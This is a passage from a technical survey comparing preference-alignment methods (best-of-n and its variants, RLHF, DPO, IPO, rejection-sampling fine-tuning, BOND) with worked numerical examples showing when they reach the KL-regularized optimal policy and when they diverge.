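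Beirami and colleagues also caution that policies with similar win rates can differ. They plot the methods for a model with three responses, which have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Best-of-4 changes these to 0.008, 0.648 and 0.344, while the policy with the highest win rate at the same KL changes them to 0.041, 0.552 and 0.408. The two policies have win rates of 71.7% and 72.4%, but the optimal one gives the worst response about five times as often.

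The argument for using win rate is that comparison data shows which response people prefer, but not by how much. Gui and colleagues argue that any change to the reward that preserves the ranking fits such data equally well. Best-of-n returns the same response after any such change, but the tilted policy can change. If a developer replaces normally distributed scores with their quantiles, the rankings stay the same, but the distance between best-of-4 and the tilted policy drops from 0.11 to 0.02 nats.

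The argument depends on how judges behave. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the percentage of judges who prefer a response does reveal the margin, so stretching the scale would change the predicted percentage. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a meaningful numerical reward exists when comparisons are the only evidence for it. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate for its number of samples, even with an imperfect reward model, provided that the model usually ranks pairs correctly. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal, but they measured expected reward and judged the reward model by its squared error. Sriraman and Block's result is about the quality of best-of-n's output, not its distance from the tilted policy, and they agree that best-of-n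 still exploits errors in the reward model when n is too large.

Whether best-of-n converges with other methods depends on the reward they optimize. Standard RLHF tilts the reference policy by the learned score. The win-rate theorem's result that best-of-n is nearly equal to the optimal policy would apply to RLHF only if the developer had first converted the scores to quantiles for each prompt.

### Soft best-of-n

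Soft best-of-n picks among the n draws with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). It was designed to reach the tilted policy for the learned score itself. As β approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n, and when β is very large, it picks one of the draws at random.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates the need for soft best-of-n with three responses that have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The rarest response is far better than the others, but best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, not the size of the gaps between them. Best-of-4 returns that response 19% of the time, for an average reward of 0.24. The tilted policy at the same true KL returns it 34% of the time, for an average reward of 0.32. The two policies are 0.24 nats apart. Ordinary best-of-n gets close to the optimal curve here only when n reaches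 about 50.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that

KL(tilted policy || soft best-of-n) ≤ sinh²( 1/(2β) ) / n

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. The tilted policy comes first here, the reverse of the usual order. At a β of 1, ten draws guarantee a distance below 0.03 nats. At a β of 0.1, a guarantee of 0.1 nats takes about 55,000 draws. The bound may be pessimistic for a particular reward, but the paper also proves that the 1/n rate can't be improved in general. The number of draws needed also grows exponentially with response length if the tilt per token stays the same. Soft best-of-n therefore removes the mismatch between ranks and margins, but large KL budgets remain expensive.

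Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a simpler variant, best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with n set to 1 plus a Poisson random number. The Poisson average can be tuned continuously. For uniform rewards, best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more KL than the tilted policy to reach the same reward, compared with 0.019 for best-of-4. Khalaf and colleagues say that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality, since scores can be mapped to quantiles. That is true of best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, which use only the ranking, but not of the tilted policy. Their description of best-of-Poisson as an approximation to RLHF therefore holds only for RLHF on quantiles.

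### How well the assumptions fit real models

The assumption that each individual response is rare is reasonable for long, open-ended answers. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n's win rate falls short of n/(n+1) by at most (n−1)/2 times the probability of the likeliest response. If no response has a probability above 0.001, the shortfall for best-of-4 is at most 0.15 percentage points. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers have most of the probability, the bound is too loose to be useful.

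The distribution of reward is a bigger uncertainty. Bradley-Terry training doesn't push scores towards a uniform distribution or an exponential shortfall, and the distribution can differ from prompt to prompt. Differences in spread alone increase the distance between the policies, because a tilted policy with one β has a higher KL on prompts where rewards vary more. Suppose rewards are normal on every prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half of the prompts and 1.5 on the rest. At an average KL of 0.64 nats, the tilted policy has a KL of 0.13 nats on each low-spread prompt and 1.15 on each high-spread prompt, while best-of-4 has 0.64 on both. The average distance between the two policies is then 0.23 nats, up from 0.11 when all prompts have the same spread. Converting scores to quantiles on each prompt would remove this effect by giving every prompt the same spread.

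*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares best-of-n with the optimal policy on sampled responses. For each test prompt, the paper takes a pool of 8,192 responses from the reference policy, weights them by exp(r/β), and computes the gold reward and KL of the resulting policy exactly on the pool. Gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the comparison budget, as it does under best-of-n. This is only weak evidence that the two policies are close, because they could follow the same growth law and still differ at every budget. The same pools contain the data needed to calculate the distance between the two policies on each prompt, which would show how close they are for a given reward model.

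## Why RLHF and DPO can end at different policies

With perfect training and enough data, DPO reaches the same tilted policy as RLHF. Actual training has far fewer comparisons than possible responses, networks that can't represent every policy, and a limited number of steps. Each of these limits can lead the two methods to different policies, even at the same KL from the reference policy.

### Responses that nobody compared

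Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Judges compare only A and B, and they pick A 75% of the time. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the log-ratios of A and B differ by log 3, the reward difference at which judges split 75 to 25. The reference policy gives A and B equal probability, so every policy that makes A three times as likely as B reaches the minimum. The probability of C does not enter the loss at all. These four policies all minimize it:

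| A | B | C | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The first two rows show that the DPO loss doesn't determine the KL. The last two show that the loss and the KL together don't determine the policy, since one policy never gives C and the other gives it more than half the time.

RLHF has to score C explicitly, but the score can be wrong because the reward model's training data also has no comparisons involving C. To end at the second policy in the table, RLHF would need a reward model that scores C 3.5 points above B, which means predicting that judges would pick C over B 97% of the time. A developer could check that prediction before training the policy.

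Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO have the same set of solutions whatever the data cover. The theorem still holds here, but it doesn't determine which of those solutions each method will reach. The comparisons leave the reward model's score for C as free as DPO's probability for C, so RLHF might also reach any policy that DPO might reach, with some reward model that fits the data equally well.

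If every response had its own parameter, RLHF and DPO would reach the same policy, about (0.62, 0.21, 0.18), because gradient descent would not change C's parameter in either method. In a neural network, however, all responses share the same weights, so training on A and B also changes the output for C. The size of that change can differ between RLHF's reward model, which outputs a score, and DPO's policy, which outputs token probabilities.

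More comparisons would remove the ambiguity. Yang and colleagues can extend a result about pairs to the whole policy only if the compared responses to each prompt form a connected graph, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two of them. In this example, one comparison between B and C would connect the graph. Real datasets contain far fewer comparisons than they would need. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) points out that some public datasets have only two responses and one label per prompt. Almost all of the policy therefore depends on how the network generalizes.

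### One-sided labels and IPO

A second problem is that each pair has only one label. Even if judges would split 75 to 25 on a pair, the winner's win rate in the dataset is 100%. If m is the amount by which the winner's log-ratio exceeds the loser's, the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(βm). With β = 0.1, this is 0.31 at m = 10, 0.007 at m = 50 and 0.00005 at m = 100. The loss keeps falling as m grows, so it has no minimum at any finite m. A larger β makes the loss flatten out at a smaller m but doesn't create a minimum.

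The KL can stay small even when a log-ratio grows without limit. If A always beats B in the example above, DPO can drive its loss to zero by removing B and rescaling the rest to (0.67, 0, 0.33), which has a KL of only 0.51 nats from the reference policy. Measuring the KL would not reveal that B had disappeared.

The reward model in RLHF trains on the same labels as DPO with the same kind of loss, so in principle its scores could grow without limit too. In practice, its training stops at finite scores, and the policy is then trained to maximize them under a separate KL penalty. DPO merges the two stages and loses this protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits this diagnosis to the work that introduced identity preference optimization (IPO), which warned that without a learned reward model, DPO may converge to always giving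 one response.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed IPO as the remedy. It replaces the Bradley-Terry score with the probability that a response beats an opponent drawn from some fixed distribution μ, usually the reference policy. This reward can't exceed 1. The best policy is again a tilted one,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( P(y beats an opponent from μ) / τ ) / Z(x)

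where τ plays the role of β. A rewriting similar to DPO's turns the objective into a loss on pairs,

L_IPO = E( ( m − 1/(2τ) )² )

Each label now pulls m towards a fixed target, and the loss rises equally whether m overshoots or falls short. When judges disagree, their labels pull m in opposite directions and partly cancel, and the loss is lowest at m = (2p − 1)/(2τ), where p is the share of judges who pick the first response. The table compares this with DPO at β = 1, with τ set to 0.23 so that the two methods give the same m at p = 75%.

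| Share picking A over B | m under DPO | m under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.76 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.15 |
| 100% | unlimited | 2.20 |

According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Azar and colleagues ran a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

Even with perfect training, IPO would reach a different policy from RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward, because IPO tilts the reference policy by win probability instead of reward. If judges always picked the higher-scoring response, a response's win probability against the reference policy would be the quantile of its score among the reference policy's responses. IPO's target would then be the policy that best-of-n nearly matches.

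IPO's target also depends on which responses each response is compared against. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the optimum that includes both the distribution of sampled responses and the reference policy. For example, two responses with Bradley-Terry scores of 4 and 3 win 98% and 95% of comparisons against a response that scores 0, but 62% and 38% against one that scores 3.5. IPO therefore separates them eight times as strongly in the second case, even though the judges' preferences are the same.

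IPO doesn't address C either, since all four policies in the first table have the same IPO loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the more general point that DPO and IPO limit how far the ratio between two compared responses moves, which is not the same as keeping the policy itself close to the reference.

### When the models can't represent the answer

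RLHF and DPO can end at different policies even with unlimited, accurately labeled data, because a language model with a fixed number of weights can't represent every policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then produces the closest fit to the judges' choices that the model can represent, and that this fit depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

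Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a reference policy that gives each a probability of 1/3. The policy being trained has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising the first response's probability therefore always lowers that of the second, which is the best response. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to match the judges' preference for the first, which makes the best response less likely.

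At β = 1 the outcome is easy to calculate:

| | Response 1 (reward 2) | Response 2 (reward 3) | Response 3 (reward 1) | KL from π_ref | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 2.42 |

The two policies have almost the same KL and are almost mirror images. DPO has lowered the expected reward below the reference policy's. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't do this, because it always has the option of leaving the policy unchanged. If most comparisons had been between the first and second responses, DPO would have moved the policy in the right direction.

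A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and a large network has far more freedom. Gopalan and colleagues have some evidence that the problem still matters at scale. They built a variant, AuxDPO, with extra variables that absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. They did not compare either method with RLHF or match the KL, so the gain shows that DPO could be improved but not that it ended at a different policy from RLHF.

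Shi and colleagues determine which method does better when either model falls short. They score policies by the RLHF objective under the true reward, so a higher-scoring policy is also closer to the tilted policy.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may not |
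| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF may not |
| No | No | Equal if both can represent the same reward functions; otherwise either can win |

They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As predicted, RLHF did better with the weak policy and DPO did better with the weak reward model. The models are small by current standards, but the experiment is a direct test because they chose which part to weaken.

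Shi and colleagues argue that the second row is more typical than the third. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy's probability for each token has to account for everything the reference policy might write afterwards. This makes the policy a more complicated function even when the reward is simple.

The same asymmetry affects how much data each method needs. For a two-token task where only k of d possible features affect the reward, Shi and colleagues prove that a reward model's squared error falls at least as fast as √(k log d / n) with n comparisons. The error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of order d/n, because the policy's target combines the few relevant features with the reference policy's behavior. The DPO bound shrinks faster as n grows, so RLHF's proven advantage disappears with enough data. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring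 constants, this happens at around 14,000 comparisons. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarce.

An earlier paper, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), found that when the reward model can't represent the true reward, RLHF has an error that no amount of data removes, whereas DPO can reduce its error by adjusting β. But adjusting β also changes the KL, so this advantage for DPO does not carry over to a comparison at a fixed KL budget.

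Swamy and colleagues offer the clearest evidence that a detour through a reward model changes the result. They trained Pythia models to summarize posts, and compared ordinary DPO with an online version. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the best and worst. Both versions used the same loss, starting model, settings and number of training steps, and the reward model learned from the same human comparisons as ordinary DPO. GPT-4o then compared the summaries with ones written by people:

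| Win rate against human summaries | Before alignment | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 26.2% | 49.7% | 56.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 30.5% | 54.9% | 60.8% |

The reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than its training data. Swamy and colleagues explain the gap in win rates by arguing that judging summaries is simpler than writing them, so the reward model generalizes better from the same data and restricts the search to policies that score well under a simple one. The 6-point gap proves that the policies differ, since their probabilities for some event must differ by at least 0.06. But the experiment didn't hold KL fixed, so the gap doesn't prove that they differ at equal KL.

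### Training that stops before the optimum

Developers often stop PPO early or leave out the KL penalty. The policy they get is then a point on a training path that may not pass through the tilted policies.

Stopping training early would have the same effect as choosing a larger β if training followed an idealized natural gradient. A natural gradient step measures its length by the change in the policy's probabilities instead of the change in the weights. If every response has its own parameter and the updates are exact, following the natural gradient of the reward without a penalty passes through every tilted policy in turn, from large β to small. Gopalan and colleagues find something similar for real parameterizations near the reference policy, where the RLHF optimum is about one natural gradient step away, so early stopping would have the same effect there too.

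Ordinary gradient ascent takes a different path because it changes each response's parameter in proportion to that response's current probability. Suppose that A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Following the exact gradient until the KL reaches 0.56 nats gives B a probability of 97% and C a probability of 0.03%. C has the highest reward but is now rarer than at the start, because B gained so much faster. The tilted policy at the same KL gives C about 3%, yet its expected reward is 0.98, compared with 0.97 for gradient ascent. PPO's updates are neither exact nor independent across responses, so this example only illustrates how a stopped run can nearly match the optimum's reward while giving rare responses very different probabilities.

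DPO has a similar problem. Hu and colleagues prove that the rewriting behind DPO no longer strictly holds once early stopping, weight decay or any other constraint limits the policy, because it assumes the policy can take any form. DPO can also converge slowly. For simple policies trained on n comparisons, Nika and colleagues bound the part of DPO's error due to incomplete training by a multiple of (1 − β/n)^t after t steps. With β = 0.1 and 10,000 comparisons, this bound takes 100,000 steps to fall by a factor of 2.7. Actual runs may converge much faster than this worst-case bound, but nothing ensures that RLHF and DPO stop at corresponding points.

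### When the reference policy favors the worse answer

The theorem of Yang and colleagues appears to show a more basic failure. It holds that RLHF and DPO optimize the same objective if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) > −( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) / β

In words, the reference policy must not favor the losing response so strongly that the tilted policy still ranks it first.

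In a small example, the reference policy gives the better response a probability of 0.1 and the worse one 0.9. The rewards differ by 1, so judges pick the better response 73% of the time, and β is 1. The condition fails because log(0.1/0.9) is −2.2, which is below −1. The tilted policy multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.7, which raises its probability to 0.23. DPO, trained on labels that split 73 to 27, minimizes its loss when the better response's log-ratio exceeds the worse one's by 1. This gives exactly the same policy, so under both methods the worse response is still more likely than the better one.

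The derivation therefore still holds. A tuned policy may not rank the preferred response first, but RLHF does not guarantee that it will. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the tilted policy prefers. They argue that the objectives differ because the DPO loss always falls as the preferred response's log-ratio rises, which puts DPO's optimum at infinity, while RLHF's is finite.

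This result comes from one-sided labels, not from the reference policy. The proof starts from the tilted policy, shifts some probability from the loser to the winner and shows that the DPO loss falls. The calculation counts only labels that favor the winner. It never uses the condition that the reference policy violates, so it also holds for a reference policy that satisfies it. In the example, increasing the gap between the log-ratios from 1 to 2 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13 if all labels favor the better response, but raises it from 0.58 to 0.66 if 27% favor the other one. The tilted policy is always DPO's optimum when the labels are representative and the policy can represent it, but never when the labels are one-sided.

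The condition is still useful as a warning about both methods. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated it for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. The log-probabilities of the two responses typically differed by tens of nats, while the average correction from the reward was 0.2. That correction implies an average reward difference of 0.02. Bradley-Terry judges would be almost evenly split at that difference, so the scores were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. But even a correction fifty times larger would be small compared with a spread of 47 nats, so many violations would remain. IPO has the same limitation. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's target is the reference policy's log-ratio plus a fixed margin, so IPO ranks every pair correctly only if the margin is larger than the reference policy's largest mistake.

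Yang and colleagues also made reference policies worse by training them on rejected responses. Starting from these policies, DPO won 15% to 17% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, while their own method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss, won 24% to 28%. The margin helps when the starting point is bad, but it does so by changing the target to a policy other than the tilted one. The experiment also didn't include an RLHF run from the same starting points, so it can't show that RLHF would have avoided the problem.

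### How far on-policy data closes the gap

Defenders of convergence can reply that many of these differences come from training on a fixed dataset. If DPO samples fresh pairs from the current policy and has them labeled, the new labels tend to reveal the policy's mistakes. For example, two samples from the policy in the first table that gave C a probability of 0.8 would pair C with A or B 32% of the time, so the next round of labels would quickly show whether that probability was justified.

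*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun et al., 2026) proves that on-policy DPO can need far fewer comparisons than learning from pairs sampled from the reference policy. The result depends on coverage, which measures how well the sampled responses represent the variation among the target policy's responses. With large enough batches, each round of on-policy DPO moves closer to the target policy, which improves coverage and makes the next batch more informative. The number of comparisons on-policy DPO needs to estimate the target's parameters to within ε grows as log(1/ε) times a coverage factor. For any learner limited to pairs from the reference policy, it can grow as 1/ε² times that factor. At ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is about 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000.

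The lower bound applies to every method that learns only from such pairs, including a reward model, so the advantage comes from the fresh data, not from either algorithm. The result also requires a first batch about as large as the coverage factor, which can grow exponentially with the distance between the reference policy and the target. The theorem assumes accurate Bradley-Terry labels and a policy that can represent the target.

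Coverage is not enough without that last assumption. According to Gopalan and colleagues, *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) argued that DPO can reach the optimal policy only if every policy it might learn gives each response at most a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference policy. The one-parameter example meets this requirement, since the reference policy gives every response a probability of 1/3, yet DPO still moved in the wrong direction. Shi and colleagues prove that when the policy is too weak, online DPO can remain worse than RLHF even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate RLHF's objective. But when the reward model and the policy are both too weak in the same way, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO.

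With a capable policy, the same sampling scheme makes online DPO's updates approximate RLHF's, and the error grows with the size of the rewards. Shi and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4 in the GPT-2 experiments, and RLHF's lead grew with the scale. Scaling up the reward has the same effect on the tilted policy as lowering β, so the approximation is best at small KL budgets.

Online DPO also needs something to label the new pairs. People are too slow and expensive to do this throughout training, so developers usually rely on a reward model or another AI system, as Swamy and colleagues did. DPO then optimizes a separate proxy reward on its own samples, much as RLHF does. On-policy data therefore brings the two methods closer partly by making DPO more like RLHF. We can learn little from this about the offline DPO that developers run on public datasets.

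## How rejection sampling fine-tuning and controlled decoding depart from the optimum

Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains a model to imitate selected responses, while controlled decoding uses a scorer to build each response step by step. In its ideal form, each method reproduces the tilted policy exactly. Developers usually run other forms, because exact filtering discards too many samples and the exact scorer is hard to learn.

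### Fine-tuning on best-of-n winners

Suppose a developer trains a model on best-of-n winners with the ordinary imitation loss, which is the average of −log π(y) over the winners. This loss equals KL(π_n || π) plus the entropy of π_n, where π_n is the best-of-n distribution. The entropy doesn't depend on π, so the loss is lowest when π equals π_n. A perfectly trained model would therefore match best-of-n while drawing only one sample per prompt. It would also be just as far from the tilted policy as best-of-n, which for n = 4 is 0.02 nats if rewards are uniform and 0.11 nats if they are normal.

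Actual training can end much further away. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on movie reviews that best-of-n had selected for positive sentiment, with n between 10 and 600. The resulting models diverged too far from the reference policy compared with those from other fine-tuning methods. A likely reason is the finite training set. With one selected review per prompt, the loss is lowest for a model that always repeats that review. If the review has 50 tokens and the reference policy gives each a probability of about 0.14, always repeating it means a KL divergence of about 100 nats, compared with only 5.4 for best-of-600. Developers stop training long before the model fully memorizes the reviews, but the loss has no KL term to stop the model at 5.4 nats.

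Developers often repeat the procedure. *RAFT* (2023), an early paper on the method, describes it as learning repeatedly from the best-of-n policy, sampling each round from the latest model. After one exact round, a response falls at or below quantile u of the reference policy with probability uⁿ. In the second round, all n draws from the new model fall there with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ = u^(n²), so k exact rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^k. Two rounds with n = 4 give best-of-16 at 1.84 nats, using 8 draws per prompt instead of 16. Five such rounds give best-of-1,024 with 20 draws.

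Each of these rounds moves the model 0.64 nats from the previous round's model, but the KL from the original reference policy grows faster, from 0.64 nats after the first round to 1.84 after the second and 3.17 after the third. Summing the per-round KLs would give only 1.91 nats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers apply rejection sampling after instruction tuning, after reinforcement learning or even later. The model that supplies the samples may therefore already be far from the reference policy.

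If every response had a fixed score, repeating exact rounds forever would produce a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response. *Faster WIND* (2024) covers the more general case, including versions that keep each round's policy close to a slowly updated earlier model. It finds that the policies approach the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete on the logarithm of their expected win rate.

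### Keeping every response above a threshold

Many developers keep every response that scores above a threshold, rather than only the best one for each prompt. This filter is optimal when a checker marks answers right or wrong. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that keeping only the correct answers, in their original proportions, gives the policy closest to the reference among all policies that are always correct. This policy is also the limit of the tilted policy as β approaches zero. If the reference policy is right 20% of the time, the filtered policy has a KL of log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats.

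Applying an exact filter of this kind a second time changes nothing, since every remaining answer already passes. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) nevertheless alternates between filtering by a 0-or-1 reward and fine-tuning over several rounds. The later rounds can help only if the earlier ones left learning incomplete or if solutions carry over to other prompts.

With graded rewards, an exact threshold filter gives the same policy as rewind-and-repeat, which did worse than best-of-n in the earlier comparison. Keeping the top 25% of responses to each prompt makes all of them four times as likely, whether they barely pass or are the best of all, at a KL of log 4 = 1.386 nats. The table compares this with best-of-n and with the policy tilted by quantile, both at the same KL (which for best-of-n requires a fractional n of about 9.8):

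| Policy at 1.386 nats | Mean quantile | From the top 1% | From the bottom 75% | Draws per kept response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 25% | 0.875 | 4.0% | 0 | 4 |
| Best-of-n | 0.908 | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.8 |
| Tilted by quantile | 0.908 | 10.3% | 6.6% | 10.9 |

The threshold policy is 0.36 nats from the optimum, which is the gap of 0.033 in mean quantile divided by the tilted policy's β of 0.092. In return, the threshold policy limits the damage from a badly wrong score. The last column also gives the largest density ratio under each policy, so an overrated response can become at most 4 times as likely under the threshold policy and 10.9 times as likely under the tilted policy. No policy with a KL of log 4 can have a maximum ratio below 4, because the average log-ratio can't exceed the largest one.

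Selection rules that keep the same share of responses can have different KLs. Taking the best one of four, the best two of eight, or everything in the top quarter of the whole distribution keeps 25% of responses, but the KLs are 0.64, 0.83 and 1.39 nats respectively. They differ because small groups vary in quality, so the best of four poor responses is kept even though a fixed threshold would reject it.

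Reward cutoffs also spread the KL unevenly across prompts. *EvolveSearch* (2025), which trains a search agent, keeps only attempts whose reward reaches a set value. If half of the attempts pass on one prompt and 1% on another, the exact filtered policy has a KL of 0.69 nats on the first and 4.61 on the second. When several attempts at one query pass, *EvolveSearch* keeps the one that used tools most, which in effect makes tool use a second reward.

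Removing duplicates also changes the target. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02 under the reference policy, and a developer draws 64 responses and keeps one copy of each correct answer. The first answer is almost certain to appear and the second has a 73% chance, so the 10-to-1 ratio between them becomes about 1.4 to 1. A tilted policy would keep the original ratio because both answers have the same reward.

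*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) puts all of these filters in one framework. It proves that the accepted samples always follow a tilted policy for a reshaped reward, which equals β times the logarithm of the average acceptance probability. For best-of-n, this reward is β(n−1) · log u. For a threshold filter, it is zero above the threshold and minus infinity below it. The paper applies the lemma to image and molecule generation, but it holds for any sampler. Every filter is therefore optimal for some reward, and two filters converge to the same policy only if their reshaped rewards agree.

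Accepting responses with probability proportional to exp(r/β) would tilt the distribution by the original reward, but *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies the low acceptance rate as the main difficulty. If the best possible response is always accepted, a typical response that scores 3 points lower has about a 1 in 160,000 chance of being accepted when β is 0.25.

### Copying a target in two directions

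Imitation learning trains the model's policy π to minimize the forward KL to a target policy p, KL(p || π), which is large when the model rarely gives responses that are common under p. RLHF instead minimizes the backward KL, KL(π || p), which is large when the model often gives responses that are rare under p. Both are zero only when π equals p, so the direction matters only if the model can't represent p or training is incomplete.

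For example, a reference policy might write two words, each X or Y with equal probability, while a checker accepts only XX and YY. The target distribution is then half XX and half YY, which the policy being trained can't represent if it has to choose the two words independently.

| | XX | XY | YX | YY | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Best fit by forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
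| Best fit by backward KL | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

Minimizing the forward KL leaves the reference policy unchanged, so half of the responses are still wrong. Minimizing the backward KL gives a policy that always writes the same correct response (YY would do equally well). Both policies are fitted to the same target, but the first has a lower KL from the reference than the target does, and the second has a higher one. Real language models can make one word depend on another, so their failures are less extreme.

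Kruszewski and colleagues tested the effect of KL direction by training a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. They used 10,000 problems and a family of objectives that runs from forward to backward KL. Models trained with objectives near the backward end had the highest success rate on a single attempt, while one trained nearer the forward end solved the most test problems within 256 attempts. They didn't run ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning, which is the forward version with all samples drawn from the reference policy. They also left open whether the models differed because their objectives had different optima or only because they took different paths in training.

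### BOND and variational best-of-n

Two methods replace or supplement imitation of the winners with a backward-KL objective. Amini and colleagues' variational best-of-n minimizes KL(π || π_n). When every individual response is rare, this is the same as maximizing

E_π( log u ) − KL(π || π_ref) / (n−1)

where u is the response's quantile under the reference policy. It is the RLHF objective with log u as the reward and 1/(n−1) as β. The developer can therefore use PPO, and raising n requires no extra samples.

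Estimating u is difficult because it takes a batch of reference responses for every prompt. For each of the 5,000 prompts in the movie review task, a statistical test could not distinguish estimates based on 250 responses from those based on 600. Even 32 responses per prompt gave competitive results, and generating them took about ten minutes on one GPU.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) combines both KL directions by adding the imitation loss on the winners to the backward-KL loss. On a news summarization task, an equal mix stayed close to best-of-n by both measures, while forward KL alone produced responses at lower quantiles. Repeated rounds with n = 2 and n = 4 followed essentially the same reward-KL curve as single runs aimed at best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16, as the rule for exact rounds predicts.

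J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, trains the model toward the best-of-2 distribution of a policy whose weights are a moving average of the model's own. It draws only two comparison responses per prompt, which is too few to estimate a response's quantile u, so it gives a response a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both and 0 otherwise. On average this reward matches log u for a median response, but it penalizes the worst responses much less. If J-BOND optimized only the backward-KL part of its objective, one exact round would produce a model that gives responses from the bottom tenth 1.6% of the time, compared with 1.0% under true best-of-2.

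Variational best-of-n and J-BOND both got more reward per nat than standard reinforcement learning did. Amini and colleagues pooled the movie review runs of four fine-tuning methods and identified those that no other run beat on both average reward and KL. Half of these were variational best-of-n runs, a third were PPO and a tenth were DPO. J-BOND did better than REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, at four settings of β on Gemma 7B. But PPO and REINFORCE are meant to reach the tilted policy, which has the highest expected reward at its KL, so a method with a different target can beat them only if they fall short of their own optimum. These results are evidence that standard training was incomplete, and they don't show that best-of-n is a better target.

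The best reward for fine-tuning also changes when developers combine methods. *InfAlign* (2024) considers a fine-tuned model that will be sampled with best-of-n. The log-quantile reward is nearly optimal for the win rate of single responses, but not for the win rate after best-of-2 or best-of-4. For those, rewards of exp(5u) and exp(10u), where u is the reward quantile, come close to the optimum. These rewards favor the very best responses much more strongly.

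### The exact rule for choosing tokens

The ideal prefix scorer given earlier turns a preference among complete responses into a preference among next tokens. Its formula follows from adding up probabilities. Let s be an unfinished response, or prefix. The probability that a response from the tilted policy begins with s is the sum of the tilted probabilities of all its completions:

π*(s) = π_ref(s) · E_ref( exp(r/β) given s ) / Z

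Dividing this expression for s followed by a token z by the expression for s alone gives the probability of z as the next token:

π*(z|s) = π_ref(z|s) · exp( (V(s,z) − V(s)) / β ), where V(s) = β · log E_ref( exp(r/β) given s )

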